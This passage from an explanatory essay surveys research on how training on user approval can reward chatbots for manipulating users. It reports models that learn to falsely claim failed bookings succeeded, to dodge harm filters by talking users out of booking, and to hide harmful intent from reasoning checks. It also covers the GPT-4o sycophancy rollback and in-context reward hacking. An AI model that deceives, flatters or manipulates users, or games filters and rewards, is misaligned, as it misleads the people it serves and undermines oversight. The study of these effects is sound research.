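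The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

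In the therapy and politics settings, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but the model learned to produce them anyway. It learned from borderline conversations that passed the filter, then produced more extreme versions of the same behavior.

Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. Training on gameable users often had no effect on scores for toxic language or sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). With 2% gameable users, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the scores even where it left the harmful behaviour in place. To detect the behaviour, a test needs to include the kind of user the model has learned to target, and a developer may not know which kind that is.

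The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this can't settle whether the model was being strategic. But someone who checked the reasoning for stated bad intentions would rarely have found any.

The study gives little information about slow changes in users. When the researchers trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns. The study also involved no real users, but according to Williams and colleagues, a concurrent study by Wen and others found that RLHF can teach models to mislead real annotators about whether answers are correct.

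### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because it had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

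The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combined this with other changes, including changes to the model's memory, that had each looked beneficial separately. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the problem. OpenAI reports no test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

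Users' reactions also influenced the decision to launch. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test acted as an outer loop that favoured the same quality as the new reward.

This case shows that training on approval can produce flattery in a deployed model, but not that the model changed its users. People liked being flattered before chatbots existed, so a model that learns to flatter them is satisfying an existing taste. In the earlier formula, flattery can raise the first term while leaving the second at zero.

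After restoring the old version, OpenAI could have checked whether the update had changed its users. If the update had made people like flattery more, those who had used it in the A/B test should have rated the old version lower than similar users who had not. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts reports this comparison, and a few days of exposure might have been too short to have an effect.

*Who's in Charge?* provides broader evidence about what real users approve of. In its data, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user (for example, by distorting their beliefs) had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Training on these ratings could therefore reward such replies. As with the GPT-4o update, though, users may have liked the replies for reasons unrelated to any change in their beliefs.

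### Rewarding long-term satisfaction

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." This could help if people enjoy flattery today and regret it next month, but it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them. For example, a chatbot that always agrees with its users might make them less tolerant of disagreement, and so more satisfied with it over the following months. Measuring satisfaction over those months might reward this effect, which a rating of a single reply would not.

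The outcome depends on whether training credits replies with users' later satisfaction, which OpenAI doesn't specify in its statement. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write that, as far as they know, companies have not widely trained language models on preferences over multi-turn conversations. Some companion chatbots may be an exception to short-term training. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper from the company CHAI Research that describes training chatbots for engagement.

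### Feedback loops while the model is running

A language model can also change its own inputs when nobody is training it. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter. The agent may read its previous tweets and write more controversial versions, which increases both engagement and toxicity. Its parameters stay the same, but the text it reads before writing each tweet includes the results of its earlier choices.

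*In-context reward hacking* occurs when a language model, while in use, optimizes an objective that may be only implicit and causes harmful side effects. "Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" studies two processes that lead to it: output refinement, in which the model revises a particular output, and policy refinement, in which it revises its general way of acting.

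Freezing a language model gives a company less protection than freezing a click predictor, because the language model can still read about the effects of its last action and adjust the next one. A frozen click predictor can't learn from the effects of its recommendations. The language model's goal comes from its task instead of a training update, so making training myopic doesn't remove it.

Fixed sets of test questions can't detect these loops, because the questions don't change in response to the answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that such tests miss the most harmful behaviour. A better test would let the agent act repeatedly in an environment that reacts to it.

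In the Twitter example, the toxicity is a side effect of the agent's pursuit of engagement, and readers' tastes need not have changed.

### Whether conversations change people

Several recent experiments measured changes in real users. In all of them, the researchers chose how the chatbot behaved, and it did not learn from the participants' ratings. The experiments can therefore show that conversations change people, but not that training favoured a model for changing them.

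Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 leading models and found that, on average, they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In a related experiment with written replies, whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to these judgments.

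Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Because the same replies changed people's judgments and won their approval, training on ratings could reward the change. But people may approve of being told they are right even when it doesn't convince them. An experimenter could test whether being convinced raises ratings by using a separate text to persuade half the participants that they were in the right, then asking everyone to rate identical replies. If the persuaded half gave higher ratings, changing people's minds would itself be a way to earn approval.

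Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. Compared with users of a neutral chatbot, users of a sycophantic one became 0.37 points more inclined, on a 7-point scale, to seek advice from it relative to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent about as much time with other people.

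This study comes closest to measuring whether use changes later ratings. Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. This can't be because the chatbot learned more about them, since the researchers erased its history after each conversation. What participants needed to feel understood may have changed, or they may have learned to explain themselves better. Their other ratings, including how helpful they found the conversations, did not rise.

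### Learning to prefer an AI

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a person, then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Talking with the AI made people more willing to choose one in future, including those who had preferred a person.

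Only participants who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. If talking with an AI shifts people's preference from human support to AI support, it might also raise the ratings they give later. The experiment didn't test this, and people who already prefer AI may differ in other ways from those who come to prefer it through use.

In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 participants talked with ChatGPT for five minutes a day. According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), preference for AI support rose by 11.6% among those assigned personal conversations, while preference for human support fell by 10.3%. Open-ended conversations led to a 9.5% rise and a 5.4% fall. Shi and colleagues found that preferences shifted only when the conversations turned personal, so familiarity with the software doesn't by itself explain the result.

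*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) similarly reports that emotional conversations raised people's later demand for AI companionship by 7.5 percentage points. Demand was higher after repeated conversations than after a single one, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies being compared, so repetition may not be the cause.

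These changes do not necessarily mean that what people want from emotional support has changed. Someone who has never confided in a chatbot may underestimate how much it can help, and raise her estimate after a good conversation. A company that trained its chatbot to increase return visits would reward the change whether it was in what she wanted or only in her estimate of the chatbot.

### Changing how people rate

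People's ratings can shift while their goals stay the same. Algorithms that learn from these ratings assume a *preference model*, a formula for how people choose between two examples of behaviour. Researchers normally adjust the formula to fit people, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately influenced annotators to answer more as the formula predicts.

Participants learned a delivery game in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. They then compared short clips of play. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, scoring −2, while another makes three moves towards it, scoring −3. Under the *partial return* model, people prefer the first clip because it scored higher, whereas under the *regret* model they prefer the second because its moves were better decisions.

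Showing participants the relevant number for each clip brought their choices closer to the intended model, as did teaching them to apply the model. Rewording the question worked only in some cases. Training in partial return still had an effect when participants moved to a new game, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that regret, the harder rule, had tired participants out.

The goal of the game stayed fixed, so only the way participants turned that goal into answers changed. Their answers became easier for the chosen model to predict. This isn't ADS, because the researchers caused the change, not the learner. But a chatbot's users might also drift towards a simpler standard, such as giving a thumbs-up to any reply with a warm tone. Their ratings would then be more predictable, even though they still wanted the same help.

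### Text that models wrote

Training data can also shift when models write some of it. This weakens the protection that next-token training offers when people wrote all the text. OpenAI describes fine-tuning its models on ideal responses that people or existing models wrote, but it doesn't report how many of these responses came from models or what effect they had.

A calculation shows how such text could become more predictable. Suppose people choose one of two phrasings 60% of the time, and a model learns this exactly. Its developers then generate text at a temperature of 0.5, which favours common phrasings by squaring each probability and rescaling the results. The first phrasing appears 69% of the time in this text. If two more models each learn only from the previous model's text and generate at the same temperature, its share rises to 84% and then 96%. The lowest achievable log loss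 on this choice falls from 0.67 to 0.16. Mixing in enough human text would slow or stop the drift.

No model in this example gains from making text easier for its successors to predict. Each one is trained to match the data it receives, and the shift is a side effect of how the developers generate text. The developers would reward this shift if they compared several ways of generating data and kept whichever gave the next model the lowest loss on more data of the same kind. That comparison would favour repetitive text. Scoring every candidate on the same human writing, collected before any of the models could influence it, would remove the advantage.
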